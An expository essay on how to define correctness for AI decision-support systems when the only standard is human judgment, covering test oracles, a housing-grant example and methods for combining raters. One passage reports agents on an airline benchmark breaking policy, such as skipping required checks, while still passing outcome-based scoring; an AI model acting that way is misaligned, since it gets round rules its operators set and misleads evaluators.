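# Defining correctness for AI decision-support systems judged against human judgment

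## What correctness means when no complete specification exists

A decision-support system is software that recommends a decision to a person, who may accept or reject it. Such systems have existed for decades. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) mentions one that helped doctors choose chemotherapy treatments, one that advised on corporate tax planning, and one that supported a bank's commercial loan decisions.

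The standard definition of correctness in computer science requires a complete specification of which outputs are right. A task like "recommend a suitable therapy" usually has no such specification, so people compare the decision-support system with human judgment instead. There are several ways to define correctness from that comparison, and they can give different results for the same system.

### Correctness relative to a specification

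A specification defines which outputs are right for which inputs. A program is correct relative to a specification if, for every input, it gives an output that the specification allows. A single wrong output makes the program incorrect, however rare the input. Computer scientists call a program partially correct if every answer it returns is right, and totally correct if it also always returns an answer. The two are equivalent for a system that answers every case.

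*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates the idea with a function that identifies leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not. A program that checks only for divisibility by 4 gets 1900 wrong, so it is incorrect under this specification. The same program would be correct if the specification were the older Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year.

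A proof of correctness is only as good as the specification behind it. Kang and Shaw (2024) point out in *tl;dr* that program verification can show only whether code and specification are consistent, not whether the specification captures what the client wanted. One of their examples is Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran the runway on landing in 1993, killing two people and injuring 56. Part of the cause was that the software controlling the thrust reversers assumed the wheels would be turning above a certain speed once the plane was on the ground, but they aquaplaned on the wet runway. Checking the code against a specification that contained this assumption could not have exposed the fault. Kang and Shaw also cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs in the code, and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems.

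Engineers distinguish verification, checking whether they built the system right, from validation, checking whether they built the right system. O'Keefe and O'Leary consider validation harder than verification for systems that give advice, because it concerns the quality of the decisions.

### The oracle and the oracle problem

Correctness is a claim about every input, but a tester can run the program on only some of them. For each run, the tester needs a way to tell a right output from a wrong one. Testers call this an oracle, a term that goes back to a 1978 paper by William Howden. A calendar can serve as the oracle for the leap-year function. For many programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, or working them out takes too much effort. This is the oracle problem.

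Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a partial function D, which returns true or false for a piece of observed behaviour but may have no verdict on some cases. They compare D with a ground truth G, which always gives the right answer but which, they concede, nobody can know except in trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is right according to G, and complete if it accepts everything that is right according to G. Suppose a program produces 100 outputs, 90 of them right, and a human checker accepts 88 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones. The checker is not sound, because it accepted 3 wrong outputs, and not complete, because it did not accept 2 of the right ones.

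When no written specification or automatic check can settle whether an output is correct, a person has to judge it, and that person may know informal rules, expectations and norms that nobody has written down. Barr and colleagues say that testers in industry are mostly in this position. They add, almost in passing, that one could regard human oracles as sound and complete by definition, which makes correctness a subjective human assessment. If the checker's verdicts define what is right, the 3 and the 2 in the example are not mistakes, because there is no longer a G to measure them against. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* instead treats oracles as heuristic devices that help a tester decide but sometimes point to the wrong decision. On that view, human judgment is fallible evidence about correctness.

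To tell which view someone is relying on, Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what that person would point to in defending a verdict. They reviewed 83 studies in which a large language model writes the oracle or acts as one, and in just over half of them the verdict rests on no specification. Where people are the judges, Mughal and Bilal count a durable written description of the intended behaviour as a specification, whoever wrote it, but not a reviewer's own decision about the case in hand. A person who challenges such a decision has less to examine.

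### Specifications that nobody can apply mechanically

Decision-support tasks have specifications, but not ones precise enough to check results against. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with stop-sign recognition. "Return only images that contain stop signs" is a simple specification of the task, but nobody has an *actionable* one, meaning a description that picks out all and only the images with stop signs in them. "Recommend a suitable therapy" has the same problem. Any doctor understands it, but nobody can write a program that takes a patient's record and a recommendation and reliably checks whether the therapy is suitable.

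Berry locates the gap using a formula from the software researchers Zave and Jackson: D, S ⊢ R. R is the requirement, a statement about the world that the client wants to be true. S is the specification, a description of how the program behaves at its interface with the world. D, which is unrelated to the oracle, stands for the assumptions about the world under which S is enough to bring about R. The wheel-speed assumption on Flight 2904 was a false D. For stop signs and therapies, the sentence everybody understands is an R, and the developer has no S for it.

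O'Keefe and O'Leary contrast expert systems, their name for software that encodes human expertise, with compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. A published standard fixes what a compiler must do, and one legal program translated wrongly is enough to show that the compiler is invalid. An expert system is both software and a model of human knowledge, and no model is perfect. Its output may also be hard to compare with anything. If the system and a human adviser each produce a different page of tax advice, it takes an expert to say how much the two differ.

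Berry proposes accepting what humans do in practice as correct, "while trying to avoid bias", and measuring how well the program mimics them.

### An example: the housing grant

Suppose a city pays a housing grant. A decision-support system reads a case file x of thirty yes/no facts and recommends f(x), either "grant" or "refuse". A caseworker then decides. An applicant is entitled to the grant if, and only if, they meet all ten of its conditions.

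Seven of the conditions are plain facts, such as whether the applicant is an adult, lives in the city, or rents the home, and one entry in the file settles each. The other three need judgment. The applicant must have made a "reasonable effort to find work", the present home must be "unsuitable", and the hardship must not be "of the applicant's own making". The remaining 23 facts bear on these three. For the effort to find work, the file records whether the applicant registered at the job centre, applied for at least five posts last month, turned down an offer, or looks after a small child.

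H(x) denotes human judgment, the decision that the chosen person or group gives for input x. At this stage, H(x) is what the caseworker would decide after reading file x.

The logic of the rule is complete. The right answer is "grant" exactly when conditions C₁(x) to C₁₀(x) are all true. The city lacks a procedure for working out the three conditions that need judgment, but a tester can check the other seven without a caseworker. If the file shows that the applicant lives elsewhere, "grant" is wrong, whatever anyone thinks about the applicant's effort to find work. Barr and colleagues call such a check a partial oracle because it works for only some inputs.

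The share of cases the partial oracle settles depends on whether one counts possible files or actual applicants. Seven yes/no facts can combine in 128 ways, and only one of these meets all seven plain conditions, so the partial oracle settles 127 out of every 128 possible files. But people who plainly do not qualify rarely apply. If 900 of 1,000 actual applicants meet the plain conditions, the partial oracle settles only the other 100 cases.

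### Three standards that can disagree

The city needs some other standard for those 900. One candidate is Berry's proposal, to match what a human would decide. Another is to match what happened, such as a firm going bankrupt, or the true classification where there is one, such as a tumour being malignant. The last is to do better than a human.

A system that matches a human expert's decisions will be wrong whenever the expert is wrong. *Expert system verification and validation* describes a personnel-selection system that one of its authors worked on. During validation, the developers found that in some test cases the human expert had missed or misread something and decided wrongly, while the system had decided correctly. If correctness meant agreement with the expert, these cases would count as system errors. The people involved instead concluded that the system was right, and its credibility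 rose.

Doing better than a human is different from matching the human or matching the facts. Suppose biopsies show that a radiologist was right on 80 out of 100 scans and a program was right on 90. The program is better than the radiologist, but it is still wrong on 10 scans, and it must disagree with the radiologist on at least 10 to score 10 higher. A program that copies a judge on every case gets the same score as the judge, so strict matching rules out improvement. That matters where the human record is poor. O'Keefe and O'Leary cite R1/XCON, a system that configured computers for the manufacturer Digital. Human performance on the task had been very mixed, and the system brought some much-needed consistency.

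The city often cannot judge a decision by the facts of the world, because the facts are missing or the decision itself helped to produce them. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a bank that withdraws its support from a company because the bank's expert predicts the company will be in trouble within a year. A year later the company is in trouble, in part because the bank withdrew. They also mention a system that advises a firm whether to bid for contracts. Past awards cannot show whether the decisions not to bid were right, since a firm never wins a contract it did not bid for.

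The housing grant has both difficulties. Whether a family still has its home a year later depends partly on whether it got the money, and no later event will show whether the applicant's effort to find work was reasonable. If there is a truth about that, it may consist in what competent people would agree on, in which case matching the world means matching human judgment. Doing better than the caseworker has the same problem, because "better" has to mean closer to some standard, and here the standard could only be another, more trusted judgment.

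Human judgment can itself be biased, which weakens it as a standard. Kang and Shaw observe that a system that replicates biased human decisions may arguably be correct and yet be unacceptable in a fair decision process. Berry acknowledges this problem with a proviso about avoiding bias. But identifying which of the caseworker's decisions are biased requires a standard other than those decisions, and a system that leaves the bias out no longer matches H(x).

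### What correctness leaves out

People also want a system to be robust, useful and explainable, and they can easily mistake any of these qualities for correctness. Kang and Shaw reproduce a list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that puts validity, resiliency and explainability under separate headings.

Robustness means, roughly, that small changes to the input leave the output alone. A program that refuses every housing application is as robust as a program can be, and it is wrong about every applicant who qualifies. A correct program, on the other hand, must sometimes react to a single fact: change "lives in the city" from yes to no in a file that deserved the grant, and the recommendation has to change with it. Stability is a virtue only where the right answer is itself stable. (Metamorphic relations, rules that link the outputs for related inputs, can also require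 a change.)

Whether a system is useful depends on the person using it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decision support for clinicians making emergency decisions, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion. Eighteen participants said they had considered the system's recommendations, but noted that these often arrived after they had made an initial decision. A correct recommendation that comes late can do little more than confirm a decision or, as several participants reported, prompt a second look at it. Some clinicians would rather have no recommendation. One participant in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), a study in intensive care, wanted to see the data and then decide. O'Keefe and O'Leary worry more about the opposite problem, a system that gives wrong advice quickly through a beautiful interface.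 Such a system may be dangerous because its polish earns it trust it does not deserve.

Kang and Shaw would replace correctness with fitness for purpose, so that the proof required depends on how bad a failure would be and how closely people supervise the system. They consider strict proof worth the effort when failures are serious and supervision is light, but would tolerate errors when failures are mild and supervision is close. Decision support in a hospital fits neither case, because a clinician can check each recommendation but a wrong one can still kill. Deciding how much error is tolerable also requires a definition of error.

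A system can make the right decision and give the wrong reason for it. Suppose it refuses an applicant who lives outside the city and tells the caseworker that the applicant has not looked hard enough for work. The refusal is correct, but the explanation is false. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes a way to test explanations separately. A language model answers questions about a decision problem written as a formal model. A model checker, which computes exactly what is true of the formal model, ranks the available actions in a given state, and the testers compare the language model's answers with that ranking. The method needs a formal model with exact answers. A tester could check the residence condition in much the same way, from the file alone, but not a claim that the applicant's effort was unreasonable.

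## Matching human judgment on every input

Under the most direct definition based on human judgment, a decision-support system is correct if f(x) = H(x) for every possible input x. This has the same form as correctness relative to a specification, with human judgment in place of the specification, so a single disagreement makes the system incorrect. In the housing grant example, the system would have to recommend what the caseworker would decide for every possible combination of the thirty yes/no facts.

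### The definition in neural-network testing

Researchers who test neural networks have stated this definition formally. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that a training procedure adjusts to fit examples, so nobody writes down the rules it follows. Networks that label images also lack an actionable specification, for the reason Berry gives for stop signs.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use F for a function that models "perfect human perception capability" and assigns each image its label. The network computes F̂, an approximation of F. Their "ultimate safety requirement" is that F̂(x) = F(x) for every x. They call this impractical because there are too many possible images and having people label them costs too much. In their experiments, they instead check whether the network gives the same label to images that are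 close together.

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define the opposite, an error. For a given input, the network f produces a score for each label, and so does a "human decision oracle" H. The network behaves erroneously on a legitimate input x if

argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x) ≠ argmaxⱼ Hⱼ(x),

where argmaxⱼ picks out the label j with the highest score. Only the top label matters. If the network scores a scan 0.55 for benign and 0.45 for malignant, and the doctor would put it at 0.95 and 0.05, there is no error. In one of their examples, a change to a medical image that no person can see flips the network's diagnosis between benign and malignant. The human oracle there is the medical expert.

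The word "legitimate" narrows the definition. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) explain why a limit like this is necessary. They studied a network, developed by Audi, that reads a road image and computes where the car should go next. They report that checking every combination of pixel values always produces counterexamples, but that experts reject these images because they lack features such as texture and look nothing like what is seen in practice. The grant example has a similar problem. If one entry records that the applicant turned down a job offer and another that the applicant has never had one, the file is a possible input but can't describe a real applicant. Somebody has to decide which files are legitimate, since H does not determine this.

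Some objections to the every-input definition show only that nobody can check whether a system meets it. Others are more serious because they show that a system could give bad advice even if it meets the definition, or good advice even if it doesn't.

### The cost of asking

Thirty yes/no facts can combine to make 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, different case files. At five minutes a file, a caseworker would need about 89 million hours to decide them all, or about 50,000 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year.

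The work of judging each file is hard to reduce. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes the general difficulty that, for many systems, the only way to know whether an output is right is to redo the system's work. If the city did finish judging every file, it would no longer need the system. It could store a billion yes/no answers in 128 megabytes, and a program that looked up each file's answer there would be correct by definition.

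The city could skip the files that the rule itself settles, which are all but one in 128. That would leave 8,388,608 files, or about 390 person-years of work. If the 23 other facts also fell into separate groups of 8, 8 and 7, one for each condition that needs judgment, the caseworker could judge each condition from its own group. That would take 256 + 256 + 128 = 640 questions, or about 53 hours at five minutes each.

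Both shortcuts depend on assumptions about H. The first requires that the caseworker never makes a mistake on a plain condition, and the second that facts about the applicant's home never affect the caseworker's verdict on the applicant's search for work. A shortcut whose assumption is false still gives the answer that the rule or the groups imply, which may not be what the caseworker would decide.

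Images allow no such reduction. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, count the possible images of 229 by 229 pixels, with 256 values for each pixel, as 256 to the power of 229², a number with more than 126,000 digits.

None of this makes the definition wrong, because there may still be a fact about what the caseworker would decide on a file nobody has opened. The cost only means the city can't find out what the decision would be for every file.

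### What a sample can establish

The city could have the caseworker decide a sample of files and compare the results with the system's. One disagreement would show that the system is incorrect, but showing that it is correct would require checking every file. Suppose the system differs from the caseworker on one million of the 1.07 billion files. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 files contains no disagreements is (1 − 1,000,000/2³⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. A sample with no disagreements is evidence of a high agreement rate on similar files, but it does not show that the system matches the caseworker on every file.

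A proof can establish a claim about every case in finitely many steps. Huang and colleagues distinguish verification, which must come with a provable guarantee, from testing, which gives up that guarantee so that it can handle larger networks. But proving that f(x) = H(x) for every input requires both sides in mathematical form, and while the network f is already a mathematical function, nobody has a formula for the caseworker's judgment H.

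Cheng and colleagues tried to get around this for the steering network. They wanted to prove claims such as "when the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering to the far left". Steering to the far left is easy to define in terms of the network's outputs, but whether the road bends to the right is a human judgment about a picture, which they consider practically impossible to write as a constraint on pixels. So they trained a second network on images that an oracle, such as a person, had labelled as showing a right bend or not. They could then check whether there is any input for which the second network detects a right bend while the first suggests steering to the far left.

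The proof assumes that the second network recognises the bend on every image, including those outside its training data. Without this assumption, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows the bend and the second network misses it. Cheng and colleagues could prove, conditionally, that the network never steers far left on a right-hand bend, but they could not prove that it never goes straight on. Even the successful proof used human judgment only through a finite set of labelled images, so it is subject to the limits of a sample.

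Like the cost, this makes the definition impossible to check, but doesn't settle whether it is the right one. People do prove that programs meet a written specification on every input. If someone wrote H down completely, the city could attempt such a proof, but that description would then be the specification, and the city would no longer need the comparison with people.

### Cases with no human answer, or several

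The equation f(x) = H(x) requires H(x) to exist and be unique, but it may not exist. Suppose a file records that the applicant turned down a job but not why. The caseworker may say that the file doesn't contain enough information to decide, and then there is no human decision for the system's "grant" or "refuse" to match.

There may also be several human answers, because caseworkers differ or because one caseworker decides the same file differently on different days. Suppose two caseworkers disagree on 12 out of 100 files. A system can agree with at most one of them on each of those 12, so no system can match both on every file, and every system will disagree with at least one of them on 6 or more files. Asking more caseworkers would measure the disagreement more accurately but would not remove it.

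People can disagree even about which digit an image shows. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) collected images that five programs had generated to make image classifiers fail. Two people looked at each image and said which digit they saw, or that it was not a digit. They agreed on whether the image was valid in 93 to 99% of cases for handwritten digits and 68 to 76% for house numbers, depending on the program that made it. People would probably disagree less about ordinary photographs, which are not made to cause classifiers to fail. However, two people who read different digits in the same image still counted as agreeing that it was valid.

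One repair is to define H(x) as the most common answer. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) do this in *SCOOTER* when they define images that fool a network but not a person. They write P_H(y | x) for the distribution of labels y that human annotators give to image x, and take the label with the largest share. This is reasonable when nine out of ten annotators agree. But if 51 out of 100 caseworkers would grant and 49 would refuse, a system that recommends refusal is incorrect under this rule, even though almost half of the caseworkers would refuse too. Fazlija and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that the original image has exactly one correct label. They point out that without this assumption, an attacker could claim to have fooled a network that had merely given another valid label.

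Other researchers do not define correctness as a single right value. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write that correctness for AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps with the help of other software, is often "distributional rather than point-valued". They add that what is acceptable may depend on who is asking, for example a product manager or a technical lead. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also recommends that testers treat correctness as a distribution of behaviours instead of a plain pass or fail.

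Requiring the system's output f(x) to equal the human judgment H(x) on every input is a flawed definition of correctness, because H(x) has no value for some inputs and several for others. On those inputs the requirement is not well-formed, and even a tester with unlimited time could not check it. A rule for choosing whose judgment counts can supply a single value in some of these cases.

### Sound answers that differ from the human's

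Even when the chosen person has one definite answer, a different answer may be just as good. Suppose 300 patients have an infection that any of three drugs would treat equally well. The doctor prescribes each drug to 100 of them, based on habit or what is in stock. A system recommends the first drug for everyone, so it agrees with the doctor on 100 patients. If correctness means matching the doctor, the other 200 recommendations are wrong, even though every patient would get a suitable drug.

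The effect of requiring the system's output to be identical to the human's depends on the range of possible outputs. If the system can only recommend "grant" or "refuse", a recommendation that differs from the caseworker's is the opposite of it, and usually they can't both be right. If the system writes a page of tax advice, its text will almost never be identical to the adviser's, so nearly every output fails. Image labels are more like the grant decision than the tax advice, which may be why equality seemed natural to people testing image classifiers.

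A city or hospital could reduce the problem by grouping outputs, so that the three drugs count as one answer. But grouping outputs amounts to deciding which ones are acceptable, and the doctor's choice for a patient does not contain that information. Requiring the system's output to equal the human's choice is too strict. Correctness must instead be defined as membership in A(x), the set of all outputs that qualified judges would accept for input x.

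### Human mistakes

Under strict matching, a system is marked wrong whenever it avoids a human mistake. If a caseworker gets 50 of 1,000 files wrong, a system that gets all 1,000 right is marked as making 50 errors, while a system that copies the caseworker is marked as making none.

The objection depends on having some way to tell that the caseworker was wrong. The plain conditions provide one. If the caseworker overlooks that the applicant lives in another city and would pay the grant, H(x) is "grant" but the correct decision under the rule is "refuse". A system that applies the rule therefore fails the definition, so the definition is wrong for such files. The objection has less force for "reasonable effort to find work", where there may be no standard beyond human judgment.

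Huang and colleagues set human labelling errors aside by treating them as part of the Bayes error, the error that remains even for the best possible classifier because the input does not fully determine the label. The techniques they survey instead address how far a trained network is from the best network of the same design. Setting labelling errors aside is reasonable for random slips, which no system could predict from the file, but it works less well for consistent mistakes. If caseworkers always count looking after a small child as a lack of effort, a network can learn the mistake perfectly, and comparing f with H will show no error.

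The function F in Sun and colleagues avoids the problem in another way, by representing perfect perception, which makes no mistakes. This makes the definition more plausible but harder to check, because no real person has perfect perception. A real annotator's label is only evidence about F, so a tester who finds a disagreement has to work out whether the network or the annotator is wrong.

A match can hide a mistake even when the reference answer is right. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) discusses benchmarks that score a conversational agent by its final outcome, for example by comparing the final database with a stored correct version. This scoring always produces a verdict, but the verdict may not be valid. The paper cites a finding by Rabinovich and colleagues on the airline tasks of one such benchmark, tau2-bench. Even where the final state matched the stored one, between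 8 and 17% of the actions that changed the database broke the airline's policy. For instance, an agent might skip a required check and still end up with the right booking. If f(x) is only the final outcome, a test for equality can therefore accept a system that reached that outcome improperly.

### The definition as an ideal

The best defence of the every-input definition is that it was meant as an ideal for practical tests to approximate, not as a test itself. Sun and colleagues use it this way when they call their own test a compromise and a proxy. The ideal can still be useful even though it is unreachable, because it defines what passing a test is supposed to be evidence of. Suppose a test accepts an image that the network calls a bird and everybody else calls a bicycle. Recognising that the test has missed an error requires some idea of the right label that doesn't come from the test.

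This is a good answer to the objections about cost and sampling. Physicians also aim at diagnoses that no test can fully confirm. But it does not help with the three drugs or the overlooked address, where approximating H more closely is not an improvement. A system might go from 99% to 100% agreement with the caseworker by learning to overlook addresses.

### Restricting the definition to unanimous cases

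Another defence is to drop the words "every possible input" from the definition. Let U be the set of inputs on which all qualified judges give the same definite answer. A system is correct if f(x) = H(x) for every x in U, and the definition does not cover other inputs. H(x) now exists and is unique wherever the definition applies.

In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest based on this idea. Teams of defenders would submit programs that take an image and output "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers could submit any image they liked, with full access to the program's code. At least three paid judges would review each image, and one judge's doubt would be enough to reject it. Judges could choose "definitely yes" only if they were also confident that no other judge would say no. The bird or bicycle had to fill at least half of the image, with nothing cut off or hidden, and it could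 not be a toy or a painting.

A program counted as broken if, for even one image, all the judges agreed on one label and the program gave the other. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules let a program abstain on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary images. The first program to stay unbroken for 90 days would win the main defender's prize.

The contest also reduced the amount of labelling needed. The requirement covered every unambiguous image of a bird or a bicycle, but the judges only had to look at the ones an attacker put forward as errors. A city could likewise pay people to find files that its grant system gets wrong. Ninety days without a successful attack would show that motivated people with access to the code had failed to find such a file, but it would not prove that none exists.

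The restriction leaves more undefined for some tasks than for others. Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably tell them apart, and they note that a program may be able to avoid confident mistakes only on unambiguous tasks. For house numbers, Riccio and Tonella discarded every image on which their two judges disagreed about validity. These made up between 24 and 32% of the images from each program.

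Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, followed a similar procedure with 364 participants, two for each image. In one experiment, an image generator produced 87 handwritten digits that a classifier apparently misread. Both judges accepted 35 of these as digits, and only 12 still showed the digit the classifier was supposed to find. With pictures of pizza, the same kind of generator produced 73 apparent errors. All 73 images were valid, and 63 kept their label. So human checks can remove most of the apparent errors on one task and very few on another.

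For the housing grant, U contains nearly all possible files, because nearly all fail a plain condition and careful caseworkers will all refuse those. U may contain a much smaller share of the 900 actual applicants who meet the plain conditions. Suppose each caseworker independently has a 90% chance of approving each of these applicants. Three caseworkers will be unanimous with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, which covers 657 applicants and leaves correctness undefined for the other 243. With ten caseworkers, the probability falls to about 35%, which covers about 314 applicants.

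On files outside U, the system could choose its recommendation at random and still count as correct. Caseworkers are also most likely to want advice on these files, since few need software when all their colleagues would give the same answer. A caseworker cannot tell from the recommendation whether a file is in U without asking the other judges, so mapping U completely with three caseworkers would take about 150,000 person-years instead of 50,000.

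Unanimous judges can still be wrong. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) uses a similar rule with programs as the judges. One of its checks admits an input only if every program in a panel of accepted solutions gives the same output. The paper says that this measures agreement within the panel and "not semantic truth", because the accepted programs may share a defect. Caseworkers with the same training may also make the same mistakes. Restricting the comparison to inputs on which all the judges agree therefore removes disputed inputs but keeps any mistake that every judge makes.

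It also makes correctness depend on the size of the panel. Suppose three caseworkers would all grant a certain file, and the system refuses it but agrees with them on every other file in U. The system is incorrect. If the city then adds a fourth caseworker who would refuse the file, the file drops out of U and the system becomes correct, even though nothing about its recommendation or the applicant has changed.

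## Whose judgment sets the standard

Restricting the definition to unanimous cases leaves out the files people most want advice on. To cover those files, the city has to decide whose judgment H(x) stands for when qualified people disagree.

Suppose five caseworkers read the same file, in which the applicant turned down a job offer and looks after a small child. Three would grant the application and two, including the most senior, would refuse it. The correct recommendation is "refuse" if H(x) is the senior caseworker's decision, "grant" if it is the majority's, and could be either if it is the decision the five reach after discussing the file. H(x) could also be the whole distribution of their answers, 60% "grant" and 40% "refuse". Or there may be a right answer that all five are trying to find, in which case their reliability matters. Suppose the two who would refuse are right 90% of the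 time, the other three are right 60% of the time, and all five err independently. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that "grant" is right is only 4%.

The reference standard is the set of answers that researchers treat as correct in an evaluation. Mermel (2021) writes in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* that, in medicine, professional opinion and practice determine which methods of obtaining these answers qualify. When developers compare a system with answers from a method that does not qualify, Mermel recommends that they claim agreement, not accuracy. For example, if a program gives the same answer as a panel of doctors on 90 of 100 scans, the developers would say that it "agrees with the panel on 90% of scans", which is a weaker claim than "is 90% accurate".

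### One expert, a vote or a discussion

The simplest choice is to define H(x) as one expert's decision. Each file the expert decides then has a single answer, which the expert can explain. But the expert's mistakes, habits and any day-to-day changes of mind also become part of the definition.

A majority vote can be more accurate than any one judge. If three caseworkers are each right on 80% of files and err independently, the majority is right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of them. Voting can also make things worse. On a difficult kind of file that each caseworker gets right only 40% of the time, the majority is right on just 35.2%. (Votes on several linked conditions can also contradict the vote on the decision itself.)

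Discussion lets people correct slips, because a caseworker who noticed an address that the others missed can point it out. It also lets a senior or confident person sway the rest. Once the group has settled on an answer, the record no longer shows that the first vote was, say, three to two.

Evaluations of symptom checkers, which tell patients what might be wrong and where to seek care, have used several of these standards. In *Online Symptom Checkers*, Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022) found that some studies took the majority answer of a group of clinicians, some took the most severe answer, and others had the clinicians discuss each case until they agreed. Some studies used only general practitioners, and others included paramedics, pharmacists or triage nurses.

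The rule for combining clinicians' answers can change the result a great deal. Suppose three clinicians each independently send a type of patient to the emergency department 10% of the time. The correct answer is then "emergency department" for 2.8% of these patients under majority vote and 27.1% under the most-severe-answer rule. A symptom checker that sends 27% of them there has about the right rate under the most-severe-answer rule, but nearly ten times the right rate under majority vote. Painter and colleagues report that symptom checkers often send people to more urgent care than they need, so the rule affects how serious that fault looks. They think differences like these probably help explain why studies of symptom checkers conflict. But the studies also differed in their cases and in who entered the symptoms, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the rule.

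### Estimating a hidden answer

A vote counts every caseworker equally, although some may be much more accurate than others. Weighting them by accuracy requires their error rates, and measuring error rates seems to require the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates and the right answers together.

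In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) set out the method and reuse its original data. Five anaesthetists read standard forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. Nobody knew the patients' true categories. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

The model assumes that each case has one unobserved true answer, z. Each rater j has a table of probabilities, θⱼ(k, y), that the rater answers y when the true answer is k. The diagonal of the table gives the probabilities of correct answers, and the other entries give the probabilities of each error. Another parameter, πₖ, is the share of cases whose true answer is k.

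1. Guess the true answer to every case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each rater gives each answer. This produces an estimate of every θⱼ and πₖ.
3. Use these estimates to work out how probable each possible true answer is for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' theorem. If the raters answered y₁, y₂ and so on, then

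P(z = k | answers) = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(m, yⱼ).

Suppose caseworkers A, B and C decide 100 files. They all agree on 62. A disagrees with the other two on 2 files, B on 18 and C on 18. In each of these groups, the majority grants half of the files and refuses half. If we use the majority vote as a first guess at the correct decision, A has an error rate of 2% and B and C each have an error rate of 18%.

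Now take the file that A would refuse and B and C would grant. If the true answer is "grant", the probability of these three decisions is 0.02 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.0134. If it is "refuse", the probability is 0.98 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0318. Since half of the files have each answer, the probability that A is right is 0.0318 / (0.0318 + 0.0134), or about 70%. A now outweighs the other two together. Repeating the steps strengthens the effect:

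| Round | A's error rate | B's and C's error rates | Probability that A is right when B and C disagree with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% | 70% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 19.5% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 19.7% | 86% |
| Limit | 0% | 20% | 100% |

In the limit, every estimated answer is A's answer. Although the procedure started from a vote, its estimate of A's error rate fell to zero because A had disagreed with the others on only two files. Pullin and colleagues warn that the original method often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are usually implausible. Their version starts from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time, and gives it roughly the weight of eight earlier ratings.

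The ratings also cannot show whether the raters are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If "grant" and "refuse" were swapped in all the estimated answers, A's error rate would be 98% instead of 2%, and the model would fit the data equally well. Starting from the majority vote assumes that the raters are mostly right.

### Errors that raters share

The formula multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is valid only if they err independently given the true answer. Once the true answer is fixed, learning that B got the file wrong must not make it more likely that C did too. This assumption may well fail for caseworkers who attended the same training.

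Suppose B and C learned to count looking after a small child as a lack of effort, and A did not. Of 100 files, 20 come from parents who deserve the grant. A grants all 20, and B and C refuse them all. On the other 80 files, B and C make no mistakes and A makes 4. The real error rates are 4% for A and 20% for B and C. But the majority vote always matches B and C, so the first round estimates their error rate at 0% and A's at 24%. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the method already treats B and C's answers as certainly correct.

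Torrance (1994) studied how dependence between observers affects such estimates for diagnostic tests, and found the same pattern. The method underestimates the error rates of observers who err together and overestimates those of any independent observers in the group. When fewer than half of the patients have the disease, it usually overestimates how many do. Torrance considered the method most dangerous when the disease is rare and the test gives many false alarms, as is common in screening.

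Adding more caseworkers with the same training would not help, because the method would count each one as independent evidence for the shared mistake. The city would need someone whose errors have a different source, or a way to check some of the answers without relying on caseworkers.

### Disagreement as error or as information

Dawid and Skene's method treats disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein defend this view in *Noise* (2021), where "noise" means unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. At an insurance company they studied, two underwriters' premiums for the same customer typically differed by 55%, about five times what the executives had expected. A customer should not pay more, or an applicant lose a grant, because of who happened to pick up the file. On this view, the remedy is to average independent judgments so that the errors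 cancel out.

On the opposing view, some disagreement among people is information about the question, and averaging destroys it. Language researchers call this disagreement human label variation. They would define H(x) as the whole distribution P_H(y | x) and judge a system by how closely it predicts the share of people who give each answer.

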